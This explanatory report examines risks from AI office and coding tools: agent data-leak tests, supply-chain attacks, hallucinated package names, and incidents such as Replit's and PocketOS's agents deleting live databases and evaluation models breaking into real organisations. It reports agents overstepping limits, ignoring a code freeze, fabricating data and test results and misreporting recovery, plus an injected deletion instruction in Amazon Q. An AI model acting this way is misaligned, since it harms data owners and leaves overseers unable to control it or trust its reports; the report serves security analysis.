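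According to 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), the models were DeepSeek, Kimi K3, Qwen, Claude and GPT-6.1, and the prompts explicitly asked for confidentiality. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leaked in 57 of their 60 runs (95%). That leaves 30 leaks in 40 runs (75%) for the other two. In 16 of the 57, the agent published entire confidential files. In other cases, the leak could be a few confidential facts in a new document, which a control that only tracks files may not detect.

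Agents often recognised during the task that the material was confidential but published it anyway. Asking a person for approval was also a weak safeguard, because in 69 of the 87 leaks the agent never raised the relevant material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied. Cyberhaven had programmed the simulated user to tell agents to use their own judgement. This probably made the results worse than they would be with a cautious manager, though even a cautious manager can't object to material the agent doesn't mention.

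People checked 29 of the runs and confirmed that confidential information had become public in every one, so the automated count is probably close to right. The 87% figure may not apply to real offices, however, because Cyberhaven tested only one invented company and one task, in which every agent had both the board papers and the power to publish. A firm could avoid giving one agent both, since an agent that analyses financial records does not usually need to post anything outside the firm. The media reported the simulation in November, and on 5 November Cyberhaven (2026) launched a product for controlling agents' use of data. The test did not include that product, so the results are not evidence that it would have prevented the leaks.

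Academic tests found lower rates. In CI-Work, a set of 125 simulated office tasks that LeadDev described in May 2026, violation rates ranged from 16% to 51%. One agent negotiating the renewal of a software contract gave the vendor appropriate facts, such as current usage and competitors' prices, but also revealed its own side's negotiating tactics, contingency budget and a planned acquisition. Agents that completed more of the work often leaked more, perhaps because they used more of the available documents.

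The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap between 16% and 87%, so none of these rates can represent AI tools in general. Researchers have also studied routine leaks less than attacks, according to *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), the Singapore AI Safety Institute's summary of a joint exercise with its Korean counterpart.

Firms can't compare models by leak rate alone, because an agent that refuses every task leaks nothing. AgentCIBench, a test from UKP Lab, therefore scores agents both on the facts they must share and on those they must not. GPT-5.4 leaked comparatively little, mainly because it refused 41.9% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model the researchers rated as both capable and careful.

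## What happens when attackers compromise an AI tool or its suppliers?

Attackers who compromise an AI tool or one of its suppliers mostly steal credentials, then use them to get into other systems. Two such thefts, through the chat agent Drift in 2025 and the software package LiteLLM in 2026, each affected at least hundreds of organisations. But most of these attackers could have done much the same with any popular software that had similar access. Two of the most alarming attacks also largely failed, at least partly because of errors in the attackers' code.

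### Why attackers want a coding assistant

A programmer's computer often holds credentials for the firm's repository, its cloud accounts and sometimes its live systems. A coding assistant runs on that computer, usually with the programmer's own permissions. Many assistants also update themselves, so anyone who can alter an update can put code on thousands of computers within hours, without anyone having to click on anything. Other firms use the software the programmer writes, so an attacker who breaks into the programmer's computer may be able to change software that runs in hundreds of companies.

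Many assistants are extensions, small programs that people download from an online marketplace to add features to a code editor. In April 2026, the security company LayerX reported that any extension installed in Cursor, an AI code editor, could read the keys and session tokens that Cursor had stored, whatever permissions the extension had. Even an extension that only changed the editor's colours could have read them. LayerX scored the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026). Cursor reportedly replied that users were responsible for deciding what to trust, and it had not fixed the flaw by 28 April.

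Large AI models are expensive to run, so criminals also steal companies' access to them and resell it, leaving the companies with the bill. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. At some organisations, the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves' access.

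### The Cursor incident of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's extension marketplace. The attack had started at another company, and each step depended on something that the next victim trusted. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, gives this sequence:

1. Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for other companies, had a key from Cursor. The key opened a read-only store of records from sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy data from the store.
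2. A small number of the session records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.
3. Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor's staff used. These held archived source code, customer support emails, summaries of some agent conversations, and more credentials, including some that customers had sent to the support team.
4. One of the stolen credentials let the attacker put files in the marketplace's cache, the store of ready copies from which it delivered extensions. The attacker placed altered versions of the Claude Code extension there.
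5. Users' editors downloaded the altered extension from the marketplace, as they would have downloaded a real update.

Cursor seems to have noticed the intruder before the fourth step, based on the order of events in its account. It had switched off the Fireworks key and begun replacing credentials, but the attacker still had at least one working credential.

The altered extension was available for a little over 11 hours, from about 2:27am to 1:35pm Pacific time. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions that day. Anyone who had set Claude Code to update automatically could have received it without doing anything, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026).

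Checking the publisher's name would not have helped. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the altered copy carried the identifier of Anthropic's real extension. Anthropic had not published the altered copy, and the attacker had not broken into Anthropic. The attacker changed only the copy that Cursor's marketplace delivered to users. Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, never held the altered copy, and Microsoft said its own marketplace was unaffected.

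### What the altered extension did

The extension tried to install a backdoor, a hidden way to log in to the computer from elsewhere. This failed on most machines. Turning on remote login requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked, and Cursor's *Security notice* adds that the malicious code contained errors. Cursor also worked with the attacker's hosting company to take the attacker's server offline.

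Other parts of the code did work. The extension added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can be used to log in to the computer, set up programs that kept running after the user had removed the extension, and sent the attacker a description of the computer. This included the user's name and email address and the names of settings that appeared to hold passwords or keys. It didn't include the passwords or keys themselves, but an attacker can use the names to learn which cloud services a programmer uses.

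By 30 October, researchers had seen no further malicious software follow the extension, according to The Hacker News. Cursor has not published how many machines the remote login worked on. The safest reading is that up to 5,000 people had a serious near miss, and that attackers may have gained access to a few of their machines. For instance, the failed step might not have protected people who had already switched on remote login.

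The earlier thefts from Cursor's own systems succeeded. Cursor says they exposed session records for fewer than 0.05% of users, none of whom had turned on its Privacy Mode. It says they also exposed API credentials, the keys that one program uses to call another, for less than 0.01% of customers. These percentages are a poor guide to how far the attacker could get, because a few overlooked credentials were enough to start the chain that led to the marketplace.

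An ordinary review would probably have missed the danger in both cases. A firm that examined the Claude Code extension before approving it would have examined the real one. At Cursor, a reviewer would have found that the Fireworks key could only read old records, so it would have seemed fairly harmless even to someone who was rating access rather than purpose. To see the risk, the reviewer would have had to know that some of the records contained working credentials.

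### Other customers of Fireworks

Fireworks had two break-ins in October. In the first, which it discovered on 6 October, the attacker used internal credentials to reach keys that a few customers had stored for evaluating models. In the second, on 23 and 24 October, the attacker got in through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The attacker took billing records, parts of customers' datasets and some unfinished models, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). Fireworks found no sign that anyone had intercepted the prompts and answers passing through its systems. It blames a well-known criminal group that was after money.

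Uber and Notion also traced incidents to Fireworks. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber had built a cloud environment for the supplier, and that an attacker with the supplier's valid credentials used this environment to read driver's licence data without setting off Uber's alerts.

Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, had transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant exposed in a breach. It had sent them to Fireworks for a feature that sorted conversations by topic, so that customers could see how their staff were using AI. The transcripts contained whatever employees had typed, so even a feature with a seemingly low-risk purpose could expose passwords and keys. Notion advised affected customers to replace any they had pasted into conversations. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that the breach affected under 1% of workspaces and that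 most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them.

The Notion case also shows how long customers can wait to learn of a supplier's breach. Fireworks first told Notion on 2 November that attackers had reached some data, which turned out to be only test material. On 6 November it warned that customer data might be involved. Notion began telling its customers on 9 November, more than a month after Fireworks discovered its first break-in. Before then, a customer's security team could not have known to replace the exposed passwords, because nobody had told it about the breach, and it may well not have known that Notion used Fireworks.

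### Amazon Q: an instruction to delete everything

In July 2025, someone added text to Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, that instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon's security bulletin says the attacker exploited a GitHub token with more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add the text to the public repository for the assistant's VS Code extension, and Amazon then shipped the change in an official release.

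The extension had close to a million installations across all versions at the time, but Amazon has not said how many people received the altered version. According to Amazon, a syntax error prevented the added code from running, and no customer's systems were changed. Amazon withdrew the release and published a clean one. The person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had deliberately made the code defective, as a protest against Amazon's security. This claim is hard to check, and it has little bearing on how the code got into an official release.

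The Amazon Q attacker, like the attacker in the Cursor incident, was able to change what a trusted extension delivers. The Cursor attacker used that access to add conventional malicious software, while the Amazon Q attacker added a plain-English request for the assistant to do the damage, which it could have carried out with its user's permissions. If the code had run, it would have started the assistant with approval requests switched off, so even users who had set it to ask before each command would not have been asked, though the assistant itself might still have refused.

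### Nx: borrowing the victim's AI tools

Nx is a free tool that programmers use to turn source code into finished software, and they download it millions of times a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of it. According to Nx, the attacker used a flaw in one of its automated processes on GitHub to steal the token for publishing new versions. The malicious versions stayed online for several hours. Some programmers received one without asking, because Nx's editor extension automatically fetched the latest version.

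The malicious code collected passwords, keys and tokens from the computer and posted them in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for AI coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it started the tool with its safety prompts switched off and asked it to list files worth stealing. Nobody had tampered with these tools, which were already on the machine with permission to read its files. Some refused the request.

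The security company Wiz counted about 1,700 users whose secrets became public in the first wave. In the second wave, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public across 480 accounts, most of which belonged to organisations. The loss was large, but it's hard to say how much the AI tools contributed, because the malicious code also gathered tokens by ordinary means, and those tokens were enough for the second wave.

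The method has since spread. Pillar Security describes a 2026 attack in which a malicious extension started every major coding agent it could find on a programmer's machine and prompted them to collect credentials.

The Nx case is a problem for any system that rates tools one by one. Even if a firm had installed Claude Code from the official source, kept it up to date and used it only for approved work, any other program running under the employee's account could still have used it.

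### Drift: one chat agent, hundreds of customers

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer sales enquiries. Outsiders talk to it, so it isn't strictly an internal AI tool, but it connects to internal systems in much the same way. Many of these companies had linked it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so that it could add new contacts. To do this, Drift held access tokens, which are credentials that let one service act inside another without a password.

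Salesloft, which owns Drift, says an attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud systems, stole customers' tokens, and used them between 8 and 18 August to copy data from those customers' Salesforce accounts. Google estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. Several were security companies, including Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

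Most of the stolen records were business contacts and support requests. Support requests can be sensitive because customers paste passwords and keys into them. Google's investigators thought the attackers were mainly looking for such credentials. Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the records stolen from it and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had used them.

The Drift breach exposed so much data because one supplier held working tokens for hundreds of customers, and those tokens could read far more than a sales chat needs. The attackers did not trick the chat agent, and its language model played no part in the theft, so they would have got the same records from an ordinary web form with the same connection to Salesforce.

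### UNC6780 and the market for AI credentials

*AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) summarises what Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google's team for tracking hackers, reported in September 2026 about a criminal group it calls UNC6780. UNC6780 targets the public stores where programmers download packages, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. It steals credentials for publishing packages, which lets it release altered versions that pass automated trust checks. It also hides malicious files in the project folders that coding assistants use, where programmers are less likely to notice them.

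Once inside, the group collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. The victim company may therefore face a different group from the one that broke in. Google expects imitators, partly because the group's malicious software is now publicly available. Google Threat Intelligence Group's earlier *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attempts to move from compromised AI software into wider company networks and to carry out ransomware attacks and extortion. It identifies UNC6780 as the group that others call TeamPCP.

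The group's best-known victim is LiteLLM, a widely used package that connects programs to AI models. In March 2026, the attackers compromised Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for vulnerabilities, and used that access to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials. *TeamPCP Compromised LiteLLM in AI Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they then released malicious versions of LiteLLM that collected AI and cloud credentials. In August, 153 gigabytes of stolen credentials appeared. They came from more than 2,000 organisations, according to *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) by CybelAngel, a security company. Being in the data doesn't mean an organisation was broken into using its credentials, and many will have replaced theirs in the five months before the data appeared.

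Google says the group mainly targets AI environments and the packages they depend on. But Trend Micro, another security company, found that the March campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure, and that it hit LiteLLM because the attackers were working through developers' tools in general. Both could be right, since the group may have come across AI credentials by accident in March and learned by September how much they sell for.

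In either case, LiteLLM was valuable to attackers because it connects to many AI models and needs a key for each. A single installation can hold keys for several suppliers as well as for the firm's cloud accounts. On a form that asks about a tool's purpose, "passes requests to AI models" would sound like routine infrastructure.

### Package names that AI invents

Coding assistants can also create an opening for attackers by mistake, because they sometimes write code that calls for a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails and the programmer looks for another package. But anyone can register an unused name in public package registries. If an attacker registers the invented name and puts malicious code under it, the next programmer who follows the same suggestion will install that code.

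In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often AI models recommend software packages that do not exist, whose names an attacker could then register. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked every recommended package against lists of real ones. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at below 4%. Across all the models, the researchers found 205,474 different invented names. The rates may be slightly too low, because a name that an attacker had already registered would have counted as real.

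An attacker needs a package name that a model will invent again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never did. An attacker could therefore find promising names by asking a model ordinary programming questions and noting which nonexistent packages it keeps recommending.

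The study's models are now well out of date. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna and colleagues, 2025) found that models with better scores on a standard coding test tended to invent fewer packages, which suggests that current models invent them less often than these rates. Agents can also look a package up before installing it. This catches an invented name that nobody has registered, which was harmless anyway, but not one that an attacker has registered. Agents also remove a safeguard, because a programmer who installs a package by hand may notice that it is two days old and has no other users.

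Researchers have shown that an attack could work. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security registered a package name that AI models kept inventing, left the package empty, and recorded more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems that copy every new package probably account for some of these, but the name also appeared in installation instructions published by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company.

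AI code editors have a related gap. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reports that Cursor, Windsurf and two others recommended extensions that did not exist in the registry they used. The editors had inherited a list of recommendations from Microsoft, whose own marketplace did have the extensions, so no model had invented the names. The danger is the same as with invented names, because an attacker could have registered the missing ones and waited for the editors to recommend them.

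Attacks that use package names invented by AI models are plausible and have good laboratory evidence behind them, but they have caused little or no known damage. No confirmed case of a large theft by this method seems to be public. Such a case would be easy to miss, because an investigator who finds a malicious package on a computer usually can't tell whether the programmer mistyped a name, found it on a website or got it from a model.

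### Which attacks needed an AI tool?

The table compares the five attacks that took place. The numbers affected measure different things, so they don't rank the cases by seriousness.

| Case | Entry point | Access gained | Number affected | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, October 2026 | Key that Cursor had given to Fireworks | Session records, some of Cursor's office services, marketplace cache | Up to 5,000 users may have received the altered extension | Theft of source code, support emails and credentials; remote login failed on most machines |
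| Amazon Q, July 2025 | GitHub token with too many permissions | Contents of an official release | Unknown; the extension had nearly a million installations | None, according to Amazon |
| Nx, August 2025 | Stolen publishing token | Programmers' computers and GitHub accounts | About 1,700 users in the first wave, 480 accounts in the second | Credentials and over 6,700 private repositories made public |
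| Drift, August 2025 | Salesloft's GitHub account | Customers' Salesforce records | More than 700 organisations, by Google's estimate | Theft of contacts, support requests and the credentials in them |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing credentials stolen through Trivy | Credentials wherever the altered package ran | More than 2,000 organisations in the leaked data | Leak of AI and cloud credentials |

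One way to judge how much AI mattered in these attacks is to imagine an ordinary program with the same access in place of the AI tool. The Drift theft would have happened the same way. The LiteLLM attack would also have worked, though the attackers would have had fewer AI keys to sell. The Nx attackers would have had no AI assistants to use, but they would still have had the stolen tokens. These three attacks caused the most confirmed damage, and all follow a pattern attackers have used against ordinary software for years.

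The Cursor incident depended only partly on AI. The last step needed none, because the altered extension installed conventional malicious software and did not use Claude. But the attacker started with records of people's work with a coding agent, which Cursor had kept and shared to train models. An ordinary code editor has little reason to collect such records, so there would have been less to steal at Fireworks.

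Only the Amazon Q attack and the invented package names depend on an AI tool, and neither is confirmed to have caused damage. They still could, since only an error in the attacker's code seems to have prevented the Amazon Q instruction from running.

A firm's best protection against most of these attacks is to take the precautions it should already take with other software, by limiting what each token can do, delaying automatic updates by a day or two, and keeping a list of which suppliers hold which keys. A short delay would have kept out both the altered Claude Code extension and the malicious versions of Nx, though it would also have held back urgent security fixes. These measures offer less protection against an instruction like the one in Amazon Q, because a scanner for malicious code can easily miss a sentence in plain English.

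## What damage can an AI tool do with the access it is given?

Even without an attacker, an AI tool can delete or change anything its permissions cover. Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents wiped the live databases of two small businesses, both of which recovered their data, and another agent reportedly interrupted one of Amazon's cloud services for 13 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had reached other organisations' systems, though the test conditions were very different from those of an ordinary office tool.

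### How access grows

A coding agent usually starts with its user's permissions, because it runs under the user's account. Nobody chose those permissions with an AI tool in mind. A senior engineer may be able to delete a live database because she occasionally has to move one, and her employer trusts her not to delete one otherwise. An agent she starts on her computer can delete the database too. It may also be able to use any credential she has left in a file there, including ones she has forgotten.

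Next, to find out why a customer's order failed, the agent needs access to the error records, then the support tickets, then the order database. At first it only proposes repairs, which the programmer applies by hand. After fifty good repairs, applying them by hand seems pointless, so the programmer lets the agent do it.

Many agents ask for approval before they run a command, and this is often the last safeguard that users remove. If an agent asks 60 times a day and each answer takes 20 seconds, the user loses 20 minutes and, more importantly, has to stay at the desk to answer. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so people get used to agreeing without reading them, or switch them off.

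Something similar seems to have happened at Amazon. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as its staff and made changes without the usual approval. Amazon also set an 80% target for developers' use of AI, which gave teams a reason to adopt the tools quickly.

As with the invented meeting summariser, none of these steps changes the tool's purpose, so nobody has a reason to reassess its risk rating. Different people may also take these steps, and an administrator who connects the agent to a database may not know that the programmer has turned off approvals.

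Stack Overflow puts the share of programmers who use AI on live systems at 20%, which gives a rough idea of how many have deliberately given AI tools this access.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds apps from plain-language requests. According to a news report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days and had built his whole app, including its database, on Replit. The agent could therefore change both the app and its live data.

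Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the database, along with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. The agent also reportedly produced fake data and test results and wrongly told him that he could not restore the database, according to the *SaaStr* entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Vanlightly, a software engineer, recounts that Lemkin tried anyway and got his data back.

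The false statement about the restore could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data. It is also a reason to be careful with the agent's "confession", which much of the coverage quoted. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission, which appears to be true, but its explanations of its own conduct are no more reliable than its statement about the restore.

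Lemkin's freeze depended on the agent obeying an instruction, because the agent still had permission to write to the database. A human contractor with the same access could also have wiped it, but few would have done so after being told repeatedly to change nothing. An instruction is usually enough for people because they understand what a freeze is for and expect trouble if they break it. With an agent, it is safer to remove the permission for as long as the freeze lasts. Replit later began separating the databases that developers experiment on from the live ones, which provides much of the same protection permanently.

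### Kiro and the interruption at Amazon

Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud customers what they are spending, reportedly went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China in mid-December 2025, according to AI Incident Database's *Kiro*. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment", as quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

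Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* reports that a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times of at least two such outages. The employee said that the engineers had let the AI resolve a problem "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says a role (a set of permissions) had the wrong settings, and that the same could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It describes the interruption as brief and extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and says it received no enquiries from customers. It calls the report of a second outage "entirely false". According to CRN, Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

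The two sides contradict each other about the second outage, and no public information settles the dispute. Their accounts of the December outage mostly agree. Somebody gave a role too much access, and Kiro used it to delete the environment, which Amazon does not deny in its reply. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done this, but an engineer fixing a fault in a live service would normally look for a smaller repair first, because deleting the environment takes the service offline until somebody rebuilds it.

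Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, whether or not AI is involved. This remedy fits either account. If TechRadar is right that the AI tools' changes had skipped the usual approval, the new rule restores a check that Amazon already applied to its staff.

The argument resumed in March after CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal Amazon documents that named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", according to Fortune (2026). CNBC reported that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, that AI was not the cause, and that its systems had let a team's mistake spread further than it should have. The original line suggests that someone at Amazon had considered AI-assisted changes a plausible cause of more than one incident, though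 the author may have deleted it because it was wrong.

### PocketOS: nine seconds and 30 hours

PocketOS is a startup that makes software for running car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, PocketOS's Cursor coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the system, on 24 April 2026. The agent found a credential for Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, on the computer and used it to delete the storage that held the live database.

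The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups kept in the same place. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway then recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Railway keeps copies at another site in case of disasters such as fires. Without them, the rental firms might have lost months of records.

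In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, writes that the agent's credential covered everything in the customer's account, the widest access Railway offers. Railway also had credentials limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that its set-up process didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest path gave people more access than they needed. Customers who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to those deletions too.

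PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed this set-up more than the model. He had an obvious reason to blame Railway, his supplier, and Railway had a reason to emphasise the agent's behaviour, but both agree that the credential was too broad and the deletion too easy.

A programmer at the same computer could have found the same credential and deleted the database just as fast, but it is harder to see why they would. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent's task did not concern the live database. Abdelwahab writes that the agent treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. A person would probably have checked what was in the storage before deleting it with a credential they had just found.

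### What an AI tool adds to a human's access

People with too much access were wiping databases long before AI agents existed. In January 2017, an engineer working late on a fault at GitLab, which hosts code for other companies, deleted the live database when he meant to clear a copy. He noticed within a second or two and stopped the deletion, but only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained. GitLab then found that several of its backup methods weren't working, and it permanently lost about six hours of customers' data, a greater permanent loss than in either the Replit or the PocketOS case.

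An AI agent is faster than a person in the steps before a deletion, although a computer carries out the command itself just as quickly for either. The agent can go from an error message to a plan to a command in seconds, which leaves no time for a colleague to ask what it is doing.

Volume probably matters more. Suppose an engineer makes ten changes a day to live systems, and one change in 100,000 is disastrous. At 250 working days a year, the firm can expect a disaster about every 40 years. If the firm hands the work to agents that are equally careful but make 1,000 changes a day, it can expect one every 100 days. Agents that were ten times as careful as the engineer would still cause one a little under every three years. Each change would be less risky than before, but the agents would make a hundred times as many, so the firm's customers would see the service fail more often.

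The third difference is the kind of mistake. Firms have designed many of their safeguards around human mistakes, such as typing a command into the wrong window when tired. A confirmation box or a red banner on the live system helps with that, but it may do little for an agent that has misunderstood the task and confirms its own request. Abdelwahab argues that agents often misjudge which system matters, and that they tend to keep going after an error where a person would stop and ask for help. This is a company's explanation of an accident on its own platform, not a measurement, but it fits the Replit case, where the agent gave false information about recovery after a deletion.

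Some of these differences favor AI tools. A firm can easily limit an agent's access to one project for one afternoon, which is hard to do with a senior engineer. It can also require the agent to ask before every deletion without causing offense, and keep a full record of what it did. Railway offers a connection for agents with short-lived credentials, limited to projects that the user selects. Abdelwahab says this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That is too strong, because an agent could still choose the wrong action from those it is allowed, but it would have fewer ways to do damage than a senior engineer has. In the PocketOS case, nobody had limited the agent's access in this way, and it ended up with more than the task needed.

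### Agents that left their test environments

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a total of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, software the model had published ran on 15 real systems, one of them at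 a security company. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed anything.

The models had to break into an invented company's computers as an exercise. Their instructions described everything as a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic thinks more advanced models may respond better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

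In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which also affected its internal use of its most advanced systems. It resumed training on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI barred internet access during the training of these models. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

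These incidents are poor evidence of how often a firm's coding assistant would break into another company, because the research systems involved differed from ordinary office tools. Anthropic's models were told to attack something, not to do office tasks such as fixing a web page or sorting the post. They had their safety training but lacked the monitoring and filters that Anthropic adds to its products and says would have blocked what happened. OpenAI's models ran with safeguards removed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Some of the models were also unavailable to the public.

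The legal position also differs because the AI Act exempts research, which makes it unclear how far the Act covers the incidents. The European Commission was nevertheless preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in early December, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its questions.

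The incidents do resemble the one at PocketOS. Anthropic observes that a test environment containing only invented companies "may appear to be low-risk". Its models did harm because they had access to more systems than anyone had realised, and in most runs they were wrong about which systems were real. PocketOS's agent was also working in a test copy, and its user apparently did not know that it could get into the live system. The agent didn't have to break in, because a valid credential was already on the computer.

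## How serious has the harm been, and did the low-risk label matter?

Hundreds of organisations have lost data or credentials in attacks on AI tools and their suppliers, but no known case has reached the level of harm that California law treats as catastrophic. No public account of these cases shows that a low-risk label led anyone to skip a check. The checks that US agencies add for high-impact AI mostly concern decisions about people, so they would probably have stopped few of these incidents.

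### Legal thresholds for serious harm

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

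The test of irreversible disruption is hard to meet. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes among its examples the loss of essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, that nobody can reliably restore. The Replit, Kiro and PocketOS incidents don't meet this test because the data or the service came back. A similar deletion at a hospital with no off-site copy might qualify.

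An office tool is most likely to meet the definition through the third result, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The European Commission would count only breaches that significantly interfere with such rights on a large scale. Its examples cover discrimination and mistaken identity, so it is unclear how large a data leak would have to be to count. The Drift theft is the best candidate, but the definition requires an incident in the AI system to have led to the harm, and Drift's language model played no part in the theft. No regulator had to decide whether it qualified, because the duty to report serious incidents did not yet apply in 2025.

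California's SB 53, a law for developers of the most powerful models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws). The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, or evading its developer's or user's control.

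No incident with an internal AI tool is known to have come near SB 53's threshold for deaths and injuries. Financial harm is harder to judge, because nobody has published a total for the Drift theft. If the 700 or more affected organisations had each lost $1.4 million, the total would have been about $1 billion. The average loss was probably much lower, since many victims lost mainly business contacts and support requests. The theft would not have counted under SB 53 whatever the total, because people carried it out, not a model.

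SB 53 covers some internal tools. The largest developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send summaries to the state, normally every three months. Firms that only buy the models don't have to do this.

The NIS2 directive sets a much lower threshold. An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe operational disruption to an organisation's services. The altered Claude Code extension in the Cursor incident might have met that test at an organisation that NIS2 covers, even though the remote login mostly failed. The Drift, LiteLLM and Nx attacks also count as high-impact harm because they hit so many organisations, but the deletions at Replit and PocketOS do not.

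A tool's risk tier also affects how much the authorities learn about an incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires only providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. They have 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. If a minimal-risk coding assistant did the same damage, its provider would not have to report it under that article.

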